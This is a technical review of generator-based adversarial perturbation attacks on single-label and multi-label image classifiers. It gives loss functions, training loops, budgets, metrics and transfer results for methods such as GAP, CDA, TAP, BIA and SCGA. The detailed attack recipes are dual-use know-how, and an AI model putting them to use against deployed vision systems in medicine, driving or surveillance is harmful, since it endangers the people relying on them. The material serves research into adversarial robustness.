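# Generative models for crafting adversarial perturbations against multi-label image classifiers

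## What a multi-label classifier decides and what an attacker can change

A multi-label image classifier is a program that decides, for each label on a fixed list, whether it applies to a picture. Given a street scene, it might report "person", "bicycle" and "car" and reject every other label. These classifiers tag photographs and help to interpret scenes, and Mahmood and Elhamifar's *Compositional Targeted Multi-Label Universal Perturbations* lists disease recognition, autonomous driving and surveillance among their safety-critical and security-critical uses. As with other neural networks, an attacker can make their output wrong with an adversarial perturbation, which is a slight, well-chosen change to a picture's pixels that leaves it looking the same to a person.

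An attacker can search for a new perturbation for every picture, or train a second neural network, called a generator, to produce each perturbation in one forward pass. Researchers first built generators to attack classifiers that choose exactly one class per picture. Multi-label classifiers pose a different problem, because an attacker can target some labels and leave the others alone, and it is no longer obvious what should count as success.

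### From logits to labels

Tsoumakas and Katakis, in *Multi-Label Classification* (2007), put the distinction in terms of sets. A single-label classifier assigns one label from a list L of disjoint labels, while a multi-label classifier assigns a subset of L. (Attack papers often write "multi-class" for single-label classifiers and "multi-object" for multi-label ones.)

Inside the network the two look alike until the last step. For each label c the network computes a real number z_c, the logit, which is larger the more the picture looks as if the label applies. A single-label classifier then passes all the logits together through the softmax function:

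p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The class probabilities are positive and sum to one, and the network predicts the class with the highest probability. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the network assigns to the correct class y.

A multi-label classifier passes each logit separately through the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which turns it into a probability between 0 and 1. The label counts as present if σ(z_c) is at least 0.5, which is the same as saying that z_c is at least 0. The matching loss is binary cross-entropy, which adds up one term per label:

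−Σ_c [ y_c log σ(z_c) + (1 − y_c) log(1 − σ(z_c)) ]

Here y_c is 1 if the label applies and 0 if it does not. An attacker can maximize either loss instead of minimizing it. In *GAMA*, Aich, Ta and colleagues (2022) compared their multi-label attack with older single-label generators, replacing cross-entropy with binary cross-entropy in the two that used it.

The 0.5 threshold is a convention. Zhang and Zhou's *A Review on Multi-Label Learning Algorithms* also describes thresholds learned from training examples. Some systems use no threshold and report the k highest-ranked labels, so an attacker has to target the ranking instead.

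### One picture, two classifiers

In a hypothetical example, a classifier with only four labels receives a picture of a person with a bicycle. The attacker finds a perturbation that lowers the logit for "person" from 3 to −1 and leaves the other three logits unchanged.

| Label | Logit, before → after | Softmax, before → after | Sigmoid, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| person | 3 → −1 | 0.72 → 0.04 | 0.95 → 0.27 |
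| bicycle | 2 → 2 | 0.26 → 0.89 | 0.88 → 0.88 |
| car | −1 → −1 | 0.01 → 0.04 | 0.27 → 0.27 |
| dog | −2 → −2 | 0.005 → 0.02 | 0.12 → 0.12 |

Under softmax, the probability of "bicycle" more than triples, making it the predicted class, although its logit has not changed. The probabilities sum to one, so any probability one class loses goes to the others. When an attacker removes the top class, a single-label classifier therefore always predicts another one, whether or not the attacker wants that.

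With sigmoid outputs, pushing the probability of "person" below 0.5 removes only that label, so the output changes from {person, bicycle} to {bicycle}. If the attacker also pushes the bicycle logit below zero, the classifier outputs no labels, which a softmax classifier cannot do. If the attacker instead raises only the car logit above zero, the output keeps both true labels and gains a false one.

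Labels in real networks are less independent than in this table. They all depend on the same pixels and mostly on the same layers, so a perturbation that moves one logit tends to move others, and the changes needed for correlated labels can conflict. But in principle each label can be switched separately, so C labels allow 2^C different outputs, while a single-label classifier has C. Four labels allow 16 outputs, and 20 allow more than a million. Zhang and Zhou call this growth the key challenge of learning from multi-label data. Mahmood and Elhamifar point out that it also affects attackers, since anyone who wants a ready-made perturbation for every combination of labels would have to compute 2^C of them. Even if an attacker targets exactly five of 25 labels at a time, there are more than 53,000 combinations.

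### The perturbation and its budget

Write x for the clean picture and δ for the perturbation, so that the classifier receives x + δ. Generator attacks usually restrict δ with an ℓ∞ budget ε:

‖δ‖∞ = max_i |δ_i| ≤ ε

The index i runs over every pixel value in every colour channel, so no value may change by more than ε. A common choice is ε = 10 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, about 4% of the range. Mahmood and Elhamifar allow 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is 12.75 on the 0 to 255 scale, so their limit is roughly a quarter larger.

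An ℓ∞ budget limits how far each value can move but not how many can. The attacker may therefore change all 150,528 values in a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the size that Aich, Ta and colleagues feed to their networks. The generator's output need not stay within the budget. In *GAMA*, the generator outputs an unrestricted picture, and a separate projection step then brings every value to within ε of the original.

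In *Multi-Label Adversarial Perturbations*, Song, Jin and colleagues (2018) set no cap on the size of the perturbation and instead search for the smallest one that achieves a given goal. They also require the perturbed picture to have the same true labels as the original, a condition that other papers tend to leave unstated. Without it, painting over the bicycle would count as a successful attack on "bicycle".

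Their method is a per-image attack: it solves a new optimisation problem for each picture and trains no generator. A generator moves that cost into training, and the trained network can then work in either of two ways. An input-conditioned perturbation is one that the generator computes from the picture in front of it, δ = G(x), so every picture gets its own. A universal perturbation is a single fixed pattern u that the attacker adds to any picture whatever. Once found, a universal perturbation costs almost nothing to use. Finding one that works is harder, since the same pattern has to succeed on pictures that have little in common. (A generator is one way to find it, and direct optimisation over a training set is another.)

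### Datasets, surrogates and victims

Four public image collections recur in this literature. Pascal VOC and MS-COCO (Common Objects in Context) are the standard benchmarks for generator attacks on multi-label classifiers. Pascal VOC has photographs with 20 everyday labels, including "person", "bicycle", "sofa" and "train". Mahmood and Elhamifar attacked 25 labels in NUS-WIDE, a database of web images from the National University of Singapore, and 100 labels in OpenImages, a large-scale collection. ImageNet provides a contrast because its pictures usually show one dominant object and its classifiers are single-label.

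The attacker trains the generator using the mistakes of a classifier called the surrogate, whose weights stay frozen. The victim is the classifier the attacker wants to fool. In *GAMA*, Aich and colleagues call an attack white-box if the surrogate and victim are the same model and the pictures come from the same dataset, and black-box if either differs. A black-box attacker here typically doesn't send queries to the victim and study the replies, as the term can imply in other security work. Instead, the attacker trains the generator on the surrogate and then runs it on the victim's pictures. If the resulting perturbations fool the victim, they are said to transfer.

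Black-box attacks vary widely in difficulty. *Leveraging Local Patch Differences in Multi-Object Scenes for Generative Adversarial Attacks* (Aich, Li and colleagues, 2022) divides them into grades. The surrogate might be, for example, a ResNet-152, a standard convolutional network, trained on Pascal VOC.

- In the white-box setting the victim is that same ResNet-152.
- In the black-box setting the victim has another architecture, for example VGG19, but it does the same task on the same dataset.
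- In the strict black-box setting the dataset changes as well, so the victim might be a VGG19 trained on MS-COCO.
- In the extreme black-box setting even the task changes, and the victim might be a single-label ImageNet classifier.

They rank the white-box setting as the least realistic and the extreme setting as the most realistic. That seems right for what the attacker knows, but the extreme setting also limits what the attacker can aim for. A victim model with a different list of labels may have no "bicycle" label to switch off, so the attack can transfer only as misclassification, and the attacker can't choose which labels change.

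### What the attacker may want

The least selective goal is to make the classifier get every label wrong. Aich and colleagues give the example of a picture of a person and a bike that the attacker wants the classifier to label as, say, a car and a dog. An attack that makes the classifier output no labels would also qualify, since it removes both true labels.

Their formal statement is weaker than their description. It requires only y ≠ ŷ, where y and ŷ are the lists of yes-or-no answers before and after the attack, so one flipped label is enough. Song and colleagues explicitly use this weaker definition, under which a "non-targeted" adversarial example is any one with at least one wrong label. An "untargeted" multi-label attack may therefore mean one wrong label in one paper and every label wrong in another, and success rates for the two are hardly comparable.

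Attackers often want a more selective change. Song and colleagues imagine a spammer who sends advertising pictures through a recommendation system. The spammer wants the system to miss that a picture is spam but still recognise it as scenery, so that it reaches people who like landscapes. They give the attacker two sets of labels, A and B. Every label in A must flip, every label in B must stay the same, and any other label may change or not. Mahmood and Elhamifar instead name one target set, Ω, and try to keep every label outside it unchanged. In both versions, the attacker has to name only the labels, not their new values, because a yes-or-no answer can only flip one way. In a targeted attack on a single-label classifier, the attacker has to name the class that the classifier should output.

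A flip can add a label as well as remove one. If Ω contains labels that are absent from the picture, the attacker tries to push their logits above zero so that the classifier reports objects that are not there. Aich and colleagues tried a version of this attack that aimed to make the classifier label every perturbed picture "person". Mahmood and Elhamifar define their universal attacks for pictures that contain the target labels, so a flip in their results is a removal.

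When a classifier ranks labels, the attacker cares about the k labels with the highest scores. *Multi-label Adversarial Attack with New Measures and Self-paced Constraint Weighting* (Su, Wu and Zhu) defines two goals for this case. An untargeted attack tries to remove every true label from the top k, while a targeted attack tries to fill the top k entirely with labels the attacker has chosen. In the paper's example, the picture shows a person, a car and a horse, and the attacker wants the top three labels to be "tv", "dining table" and "train".

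Changing the top-k ranking is a different problem from moving labels across a threshold. Suppose that, in the earlier example of the person with the bicycle, a perturbation lowers the sigmoid values of the two true labels to 0.45 and 0.40 while "car" stays at 0.27 and "dog" at 0.12. A threshold classifier reports nothing, but the top two are still "person" and "bicycle", so the ranking attack has failed. If the perturbation instead leaves "person" and "bicycle" at 0.95 and 0.88 and raises "car" and "dog" to 0.98 and 0.97, the top two are both wrong, but the threshold classifier still reports both true labels alongside two false ones. Su and colleagues cover both cases in their untargeted attack by aiming to push the true labels out of the top k and below 0.5.

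### Three scores

For attacks that try to get everything wrong, the usual measure is the Hamming score. Let Y_i be the set of true labels of picture i and Z_i the set that the classifier reports, over N pictures:

Hamming score = (1/N) Σ_i |Y_i ∩ Z_i| / |Y_i ∪ Z_i|

For each picture, this measure divides the number of labels that truth and prediction share by the number that appear in either. Tsoumakas and Katakis call the same formula "accuracy" and trace it to a 2004 paper by Godbole and Sarawagi. The attack papers also use different names. *GAMA* reports a "hamming score" and the patch-difference paper an "accuracy", but it is fairly safe to treat them as one measure. Both papers cite Godbole and Sarawagi for it, and their figures for unattacked classifiers are almost identical, with ResNet-152 scoring 83.12% on Pascal VOC in both. A lower score means a stronger attack, but even unattacked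 classifiers can score well below 100%. ResNet-152 gets about 68% on MS-COCO.

The next table applies the score to the picture of the person and the bicycle, now with a list of 20 labels, as in Pascal VOC. The last column gives the per-label accuracy, the share of the 20 yes-or-no answers that are right.

| Classifier reports | Shared / in either | Hamming score | Per-label accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
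| {person, bicycle} | 2 / 2 | 1 | 100% |
| {person, bicycle, car} | 2 / 3 | 2/3 | 95% |
| {person} | 1 / 2 | 1/2 | 95% |
| nothing | 0 / 2 | 0 | 90% |
| {car, dog} | 0 / 4 | 0 | 80% |

Per-label accuracy is a poor guide here. A classifier that finds nothing in the picture still scores 90%, because it is right about the 18 of 20 labels that are absent, such as sheep and sofa. The Hamming score ignores these correct rejections. It is easily confused with the Hamming loss, which scikit-learn's *sklearn.metrics.hamming loss* page defines as the fraction of labels predicted incorrectly. One minus the Hamming loss is the per-label accuracy, as Zhang and Zhou note, and the table shows how far that can be from the Hamming score. Subset accuracy, the share of pictures whose label set is exactly right, is stricter. It would give 1 to the first row and 0 to the other four, so it does not distinguish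 a single stray "car" from a total failure.

The Hamming score has limitations too. For an image labelled {person, bicycle}, it is 0 both for an empty output and for {car, dog}, though a security camera that reports nothing and one that reports a dog cause different problems for their users. It also doesn't suit selective attacks. If the goal is to remove "person" and leave "bicycle", the perfect result is {bicycle}, which scores 1/2, but an attack that removes both labels scores 0 and so looks better.

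For a target set Ω, then, Mahmood and Elhamifar use a pair of rates. Let I_Ω be the attacked pictures that contain the labels in Ω, and A_Ω those among them on which the attack succeeds. The fooling rate is the share of successes:

Fooling rate = |A_Ω| / |I_Ω|

The non-target flip rate measures the collateral damage. It takes the successful pictures only and asks what share of the labels outside Ω changed:

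Non-target flip rate = (1/|A_Ω|) Σ_{k ∈ A_Ω} (non-target labels flipped in picture k) / (C − |Ω|)

Suppose a classifier with 20 labels outputs {person, bicycle} for the clean image, and Ω = {person}, which leaves 19 labels to protect. An attack that changes the output to {bicycle} succeeds with a flip rate of 0. An attack that empties the output also succeeds, but it flips one of the 19 protected labels, or about 5%. Changing the output to {car, dog} flips three, or about 16%. If the output is still {person, bicycle}, the attack has failed, which lowers the fooling rate but does not affect the flip rate.

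That last rule means that the two rates only make sense together. A weak attack that succeeds on a few easy pictures can have a very low flip rate, and an attack that never succeeds has no flip rate to report. The flip rate also counts changes from the classifier's output on the clean picture, whether or not that output was correct, whereas the Hamming score uses the true labels. If the classifier had missed the bicycle in the clean picture, the Hamming score would count that as an error, but the flip rate would record a change only if the attack made the classifier report the bicycle.

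## Perturbation generators for single-label classifiers, from 2017

The generators that attack multi-label classifiers are based on ones that researchers built against ImageNet classifiers, and attackers still train them in much the same way. Shumeet Baluja and Ian Fischer introduced an early example, the adversarial transformation network, in 2017. It takes an image and returns an altered one that the classifier assigns to a class the attacker chose, but it sets no fixed limit on the size of the alteration.

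Generators that limit the size of the perturbation followed in December 2017, when three groups posted papers within four days. *Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues, 2017) described a method now known as GAP, which makes both universal and input-conditioned perturbations. *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models* (Hayes and Danezis, 2017) and *NAG* (Mopuri, Ojha and colleagues) focused on universal ones. Stronger attacks have since surpassed all three, so their scores are mostly of historical interest.

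### The training loop

Before training, the attacker chooses a surrogate, freezes its weights and gives the generator random ones. The attacker then repeats these steps, one batch of pictures at a time:

1. Feed the generator an input. For an input-conditioned perturbation this is the training picture x. For a universal perturbation it is noise, either one fixed pattern that never changes (GAP) or a fresh random vector each time (the other two).
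2. Run the generator forward once. Its raw output is a perturbation or, in some designs, a whole altered picture.
3. Scale or clip that output to fit the budget ε.
4. Form the perturbed picture x′, trim its pixel values to the valid range and run it through the surrogate.
5. Compute a loss that is lower the more badly the surrogate goes wrong.
6. Backpropagate the loss through the surrogate and into the generator, then update the generator's weights only.

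The attacker has to know the surrogate's weights, because the gradient in step 6 passes through every layer of that network. After training, the attacker no longer needs the surrogate. To use a universal perturbation, the attacker needs only a pattern that the generator has produced, not the generator itself.

The two ways of meeting the budget in step 3 behave differently. GAP scales the whole perturbation by one factor:

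δ = G(z) · min(1, ε / ‖G(z)‖∞)

Later generators mostly output a picture and clip it value by value:

x′ = min(x + ε, max(G(x), x − ε))

Suppose ε is 10 and the raw output would change one pixel value by 50 and another by 8. Scaling divides both changes by five, leaving 10 and 1.6. Clipping cuts the first to 10 and keeps the second at 8, so it uses more of the budget but distorts the pattern.

The set-up resembles a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to make realistic pictures while a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. Here the frozen surrogate replaces the discriminator. Only the generator is trained, so there is no need to balance two competing networks, which Mopuri and colleagues count as an advantage. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes a 2018 method that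 does train the generator against a discriminator. Poursaeed and colleagues tried combining a GAN loss with their own loss and got worse results.

### What a generator costs

Poursaeed and colleagues measured 0.28 milliseconds per picture for a generator that attacks Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier. They contrast this with a strong per-image attack by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, which took several minutes per picture. The 0.28 milliseconds looks too low, because the same type of generator needed 336 milliseconds for street scenes with only about six times as many pixels. Batching or some other timing detail probably explains part of the difference, but even 336 milliseconds is far less than the several minutes the per-image attack took.

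Other per-image attacks need less computation than Carlini and Wagner's. In *Beyond ImageNet Attack*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) ran theirs for 100 steps per picture, with each step taking a forward and a backward pass through the surrogate. They trained their generators on one pass through ImageNet's 1.2 million training pictures. Training a generator this way takes roughly as many backward passes through the surrogate as attacking 12,000 pictures individually. An attacker with a few hundred pictures to alter would therefore save no computation by training a generator on that scale.

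Generators can be trained on fewer images. In *Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations*, Nakka and Salzmann compared three input-conditioned generators and found that they improved little beyond about 5,000 training images. Universal perturbations may need more. For the classifier ResNet-152, Mopuri and colleagues got a fooling rate (here, the share of images whose predicted class changes) of 62% with 1,000 training images, 87% with 10,000 and 91% with 50,000.

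### Three generators from December 2017

Hayes and Danezis call their generator a universal adversarial network. It turns a vector of 100 random numbers into a perturbation. Let c be the class that the surrogate predicts for the clean picture and p_i the probability it gives class i on the perturbed one. The loss is

L = max{ log p_c − max_{i≠c} log p_i , −κ } + α‖δ‖

The difference of logarithms measures how far class c scores above the highest-scoring other class. With κ set to 0, as in their experiments, this part of the loss reaches its minimum as soon as another class scores higher than c, and the generator then only has to reduce the size of the perturbation. They also start with a perturbation at about a tenth of the budget and enlarge it whenever the loss stops falling.

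In GAP the loss is the negative logarithm of the cross-entropy H between the surrogate's output for x′ and the true class y:

L = −log H(F(x′), y)

Taking the logarithm divides the gradient by H, so the gradient shrinks once the surrogate is badly wrong. Poursaeed and colleagues got similar results by moving each image towards the class to which the surrogate gives the lowest probability. For a targeted attack, they minimise log H(F(x′), t), where t is the class the attacker wants.

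A generator fed with random noise can ignore the noise and always output the same pattern. In NAG (Network for Adversary Generation), Mopuri and colleagues add a diversity term to prevent this. Their fooling loss is −log(1 − q_c), where q_c is the probability that the classifier still gives the original class. The diversity loss is

L_d = −Σ_n d( F(x_n + δ_n), F(x_n + δ_n′) )

Here δ_n and δ_n′ are two different perturbations from the same batch, and d is the cosine distance between the classifier's two outputs. Each training picture goes through the classifier once with each perturbation, and the loss falls if the outputs differ. The two losses have equal weight.

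The table compares universal perturbations for VGG-19 on ImageNet, with ε = 10. Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues introduced universal perturbations. Their method uses no generator and builds the perturbation one image at a time.

| Method | Input to the generator | Success on VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues | no generator | 77.8% |
| GAP | one fixed noise pattern | 80.1% |
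| Universal adversarial network | 100 random numbers | 84.6% |
| NAG | 10 random numbers | 83.8% |

These differences are too small to rank the methods. When Hayes and Danezis ran the Moosavi-Dezfooli method themselves, it reached 82.3%, which would put it above GAP. Their figures are the classifier's error rates, whereas the others are fooling rates. They write that their network consistently beats the older method. This is true with an ℓ∞ budget, but with a Euclidean budget the older method did better on four of the six classifiers on held-out pictures.

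In Poursaeed and colleagues' targeted attacks on Inception-v3, input-conditioned perturbations forced the chosen class on an average of 89.1% of pictures across ten classes, compared with 52.0% for universal perturbations. But in untargeted attacks on VGG-16, the input-conditioned generator succeeded on only 80.8% of pictures, compared with 83.7% for the universal pattern. A generator that sees the picture could always ignore it, so it should do at least as well as a universal one. The input-conditioned generator's training must therefore have fallen short of what the network could do.

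NAG's diversity term had a measurable effect. On VGG-F, a small older network, 257 of the 1,000 classes made up 95% of the labels that the classifier predicted after the attack. With the Moosavi-Dezfooli method it was 173. Mopuri and colleagues also took ten points along a line between two noise vectors for ResNet-152. The perturbation changed gradually from one point to the next, while the fooling rate stayed between 87% and 88%. (Later researchers conditioned NAG on several labels at once.)

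### Comparing the perturbed picture with the clean one

These perturbations often failed on other classifiers. A universal GAP perturbation for ResNet-152 fooled that network on 79.5% of pictures but VGG-16 on only 31.9%. One remedy is to train the generator against several classifiers. Mopuri and colleagues trained one against four networks, and its perturbations fooled three others on 76.4% of pictures on average. The best generator trained against just one of the four averaged 71.3%.

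Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, changed the loss instead. Ordinary cross-entropy depends only on how the surrogate responds to the perturbed picture. Their attack, which later papers call CDA (cross-domain attack), also uses the response to the clean picture. If z and z′ are the logits for the clean and perturbed pictures, the generator maximises a relativistic cross-entropy:

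L = −log [ exp(z′_y − z_y) / Σ_k exp(z′_k − z_k) ]

This loss is cross-entropy applied to the changes in the logits. It is large when the logit of class y has fallen relative to the others, whatever its original value. The attacker can use the surrogate's prediction for y, so the training images need no labels.

For ordinary cross-entropy, the derivative with respect to z′_i is p′_i − [i = y], where p′_i is the softmax probability and [i = y] is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. The relativistic loss has the same form, with p′_i replaced by r_i, the softmax of the changes in the logits. When the generator has barely altered the picture, these changes are close to zero, so r_i is about 1/C with C classes. With 1,000 classes, the gradient on the correct logit is then about −0.999, whereas ordinary cross-entropy gives −0.01 if the surrogate assigns the correct class a probability of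 99%.

Ordinary cross-entropy produces almost no gradient from the images that the surrogate classifies most confidently, but the relativistic version weights them about as heavily as the rest. Naseer and colleagues also suggest that the comparison gives the generator a "contrastive" signal that does not depend on the kind of image. That may be true, but the stronger gradients alone could explain much of the improvement.

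They trained generators on paintings, with ResNet-152 as the surrogate, and used them to attack four other ImageNet classifiers. The relativistic loss raised the fooling rate from 79.2% to 87.0% on VGG-16 and from 66.5% to 75.2% on DenseNet-121.

They also tried a network that diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays as the surrogate. A generator trained against it on comic-book pictures, with ε = 10, fooled VGG-19 on 48.5% of ImageNet pictures and ResNet-50 on 33.7%. Random noise of the same size fooled them on 23.6% and 18.1%. The attack therefore transfers between fields, but these rates are far below the 99% in the paper's abstract, which comes from attacks with an ImageNet surrogate.

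Even with an ImageNet surrogate, CDA did not always win. Generators trained against VGG-16 fooled VGG-19 almost every time but ResNet-152 on only 48% to 58% of pictures, depending on the training set. The Moosavi-Dezfooli perturbation, from before any of these generators, reached 63% there. (Naseer and colleagues call their generator a universal function, but it computes a new perturbation for every picture, so its perturbations are input-conditioned.)

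### Attacking the middle layers

Nakka and Salzmann stopped using the surrogate's outputs altogether. Their 2021 attack, which other papers call TAP, LTP or TDA, pushes apart the activations that the clean and perturbed pictures produce in a middle layer ℓ. The generator maximises

L = ‖f_ℓ(x) − f_ℓ(x′)‖²

where f_ℓ(x) holds all the activations of that layer and the double bars denote the ordinary sum-of-squares length. The rest of the loop is unchanged. The disturbed activations pass on through the later layers and usually end in a wrong prediction, although the loss contains no class at all.

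*Beyond ImageNet Attack* (BIA) uses the same idea, but its generator minimises the cosine similarity between f_ℓ(x) and f_ℓ(x′). A perturbation that doubled every activation would produce a large squared distance but leave the cosine similarity at 1. To lower it, the generator has to change the activations relative to one another.

Nakka and Salzmann explain their choice of a middle layer by what filters at each depth detect. The earliest filters detect colours and edges and are similar in all networks, but disrupting them takes a larger perturbation budget. Filters near the output respond to whole objects and differ between networks and tasks, so attacks on them work well on the surrogate but transfer poorly. Filters in the middle layers detect textures and other patterns, and are similar across architectures. The generator's raw outputs contained repeating patterns that matched the filters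 it disrupted most.

That evidence consists mainly of pictures of filters, and resemblance between filters doesn't prove that they cause the transfer. The fooling rates are more convincing. In this comparison all three generators used VGG-16 as the surrogate, trained on ImageNet and had a budget of 10:

| Victim | GAP | CDA | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 (white-box) | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 53.5% | 53.6% | 68.4% |
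| Inception-v3 | 41.7% | 43.2% | 46.6% |
| DenseNet-121 | 58.9% | 66.5% | 84.7% |
| SqueezeNet | 67.8% | 70.6% | 86.5% |

TAP is slightly weaker on the surrogate but stronger on every other network. Across five surrogates, the average fooling rate on unseen victim networks was 73.5% for GAP, 76.5% for CDA and 86.8% for TAP.

Naseer and colleagues reported that CDA fooled VGG-16 on 99.6% of images, against GAP's published 80.8%. When Nakka and Salzmann trained GAP themselves, it reached 99.9%, so the earlier difference probably came from how each group trained its generator. In transfer, CDA leads GAP by only three points. With the chest X-ray network as the surrogate, CDA falls behind, averaging 50.0% against 59.0% for GAP and 68.5% for TAP.

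Nakka and Salzmann also came close to the multi-label problem by attacking object detectors, which find and name every object in a picture. Without an attack, the detectors' mean average precision (a score for finding the right objects in the right places) on Pascal VOC was 62.7%. Generators trained against ImageNet classifiers on ImageNet pictures cut it to 9.3% with TAP and to about 14.5% with GAP or CDA. The perturbation budget was 16 instead of 10. A loss on middle-layer features evidently works without a single dominant object in the picture.

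"Middle" is a loose description. Nakka and Salzmann tried about five blocks in each surrogate and kept the best. For VGG-16 they chose the first convolution of the fourth stage, while Zhang and colleagues chose the pooling layer immediately before it. In ResNet-152 the two choices are a whole stage, or 36 blocks, apart. An attacker who picks a layer too near the output has the same problem as CDA, and one who picks a layer too early runs out of perturbation budget. The best layer did not depend on the victim, so one search per surrogate is enough. Nakka and Salzmann do not guarantee that their layers are the best possible, and suggest that combining layers might work better.

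BIA is designed to attack classifiers whose classes differ from those in the generator's training data. Zhang and colleagues trained the generator on ImageNet and attacked classifiers for birds, cars and aircraft, whose average accuracy on clean pictures was 90.9%. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, CDA lowered the average to 69.9% and BIA lowered it to 51.1%. With DenseNet-169 as the surrogate, BIA lowered it to 29.2%, so the choice of surrogate mattered about as much as the choice of loss.

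The method has two optional additions. The first randomly shifts the brightness and contrast of the training pictures so that they resemble other datasets more. The second averages a layer's feature maps into one map and uses it to give more weight to the places where most channels respond. With VGG-16, the first lowered the average on birds, cars and aircraft further, to 43.2%, and the second lowered it to 40.7%.

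BIA was less effective on small, coarse images. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, it reduced accuracy only from 96.0% to 90.4%. With DenseNet-169 as the surrogate, CDA was slightly stronger than plain BIA, leaving an average accuracy of 65.1% compared with 66.7%. BIA beat CDA in that setting only with the random shifts added, although Zhang and colleagues write that their methods consistently beat earlier ones on such datasets.

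Later work has continued to target middle-layer features. *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* (2025) applies a similar feature-distance loss to vision transformers that learned their features without labels. According to *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review and benchmark, targeted attacks on intermediate features also consistently transfer better than targeted attacks on the logits. M3D had the highest average success of the generator attacks in that benchmark. It is based on a theoretical argument that transfer depends on how well the attack works on the surrogates and how much the surrogates disagree.

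### One generator for many target classes

A targeted GAP generator can target only one class, so an attacker who wants to target all 1,000 ImageNet classes has to train 1,000 generators. *GAP++* (2020) presents an early alternative, built on GAP's architecture, in which the generator takes the target class as a second input.

Targeted generators tend to produce perturbations that resemble the target class. Hayes and Danezis saw a golf-ball texture in their perturbations for the class "golf ball". *Boosting Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples via Hierarchical Generative Networks* (2021) reports a direct test. The researchers took perturbations from a generator trained against Inception-v3, stretched them to the full range of pixel values and fed them to other classifiers without an underlying image. The average probability assigned to the target class was 0.46 for DenseNet, 0.44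 for Inception-v4 and 0.35 for ResNet-152, compared with less than 0.01 for perturbations from a per-image attack. Classifiers trained on the same dataset seem to recognise similar features of a class, which would explain why these patterns transfer.

In *AIM* (2025) the second input is a guiding picture. An added module extracts features from it and uses them to rescale and shift the activations inside the generator:

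h′ = α · h + β

Here h is a feature map in the generator, and the module sets α and β. The guiding picture shows the target class in a targeted attack and can show any wrong class in an untargeted one. CGNC (2024), CD-MTA (2025), Dual-Flow (2025) and TGAF (2026) are other recent generators for many target classes.

### Consistency inside the generator

The attacks described so far change the loss or the inputs without examining the generator's internal layers. In *Improving Black-Box Generative Attacks via Generator Semantic Consistency*, Jeong, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied the generator's intermediate activations. The usual generator shrinks the image, passes it through six residual blocks and enlarges it again. They found that the object's outline is clear in the first two blocks and blurs in the later ones. To measure this, they split each block's activations into foreground and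 background and computed the overlap with the true outline. In BIA's generator, the overlap fell from 36% in the early blocks to 30% in the late ones.

Their method, SCGA, trains two copies of the generator. The student learns in the usual way. After each step, the teacher's weights θ′ move slightly towards the student's weights θ:

θ′ ← 0.999 θ′ + 0.001 θ

This running average smooths out the student's short-term fluctuations. An extra loss term then keeps the student's activations in the first two blocks close to the teacher's:

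L = cos( f_ℓ(x), f_ℓ(x′) ) + 0.7 Σ_b w_b · max( 0, τ − cos(g_b, g′_b) )

The first cosine is BIA's loss on the surrogate. In the sum, g_b and g′_b are the student's and teacher's activations in block b, w_b is a learned weight, and τ is the similarity below which the penalty starts. The attacker keeps the teacher after training, so an attack takes no more computation than before. Other generators can use the same penalty with their own losses.

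The next table gives the average accuracy of the bird, car and aircraft classifiers under each attack, so lower is better for the attacker.

| Attack | Alone | With SCGA |
|---|---|---|
| CDA | 69.9% | 54.8% |
| TAP | 49.9% | 40.8% |
| BIA | 51.1% | 47.1% |

TAP with SCGA has the lowest average, 40.8%, in a comparison that also includes newer attacks. So TAP's loss, from 2021, is still competitive if the attacker trains the generator more carefully.

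On other ImageNet classifiers, including transformers, SCGA's benefit varies more from attack to attack. It lowered the victims' average accuracy by 6.9 points for CDA and 6.3 for TAP, but by 1.1 points for BIA, from 45.2% to 44.1%. The difference was only 0.07 points for the newest text-guided attack in the comparison.

Jeong and colleagues attribute the gains to steadier overlap with the object from block to block. That fits most of their results, but not those for TAP. With SCGA, TAP's overlap varied more between blocks (the standard deviation rose from 2.59 to 2.98), yet it had some of the largest gains in transfer. Either the measure is incomplete or the penalty also helps in another way.

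They also propose the accidental correction rate, the share of initially misclassified pictures that the victim classifies correctly after the attack. On ImageNet victims, it was 8.5% for BIA and 8.3% with SCGA. A fooling rate counts these corrections as successes because the prediction changed. With several labels per picture, one perturbation could remove a correct label and restore a missed one at the same time.

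### What carries over to multi-label classifiers

An attacker can keep the training loop and replace the surrogate with a multi-label classifier. TAP, BIA and SCGA need no other change, since their losses contain neither labels nor class probabilities. GAP and CDA also need binary cross-entropy in place of cross-entropy, as in Aich and colleagues' comparison.

The replacement changes what the generator learns to do. An attacker who maximises binary cross-entropy follows the gradient σ(z′_c) − y_c for each label c. A relativistic version, applied label by label, has the gradient σ(z′_c − z_c) − y_c. For the earlier example of a person with a bicycle, before the generator has changed anything, these come to:

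| Label | Clean logit | In the picture? | Binary cross-entropy | Relativistic version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| person | 3 | yes | −0.05 | −0.5 |
| bicycle | 2 | yes | −0.12 | −0.5 |
| car | −1 | no | +0.27 | +0.5 |
| dog | −2 | no | +0.12 | +0.5 |

A negative number pushes the logit down. With plain binary cross-entropy, the strongest push is towards adding a false "car", because the classifier is least sure about that label, and the weakest is towards removing "person". The relativistic version pushes all four labels equally at the start. On a list of 20 labels with two present, however, 18 of the 20 pushes would be towards adding labels. False labels lower the Hamming score, but the score reaches zero only when every true label is gone. An attacker who cares most about removing objects could restrict the sum to the labels that are present.

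NAG's fooling loss adapts easily to multi-label classifiers, since −log(1 − σ(z′_c)) can be summed over the true labels. Hayes and Danezis's loss compares the predicted class with the next most likely class. Labels don't compete in a multi-label classifier, so the loss has to use each label's own logit, which measures how far the label is above the threshold of zero. GAP's least likely class has no close equivalent. The nearest is probably to flip the prediction for every label, which may be impossible within the perturbation budget.

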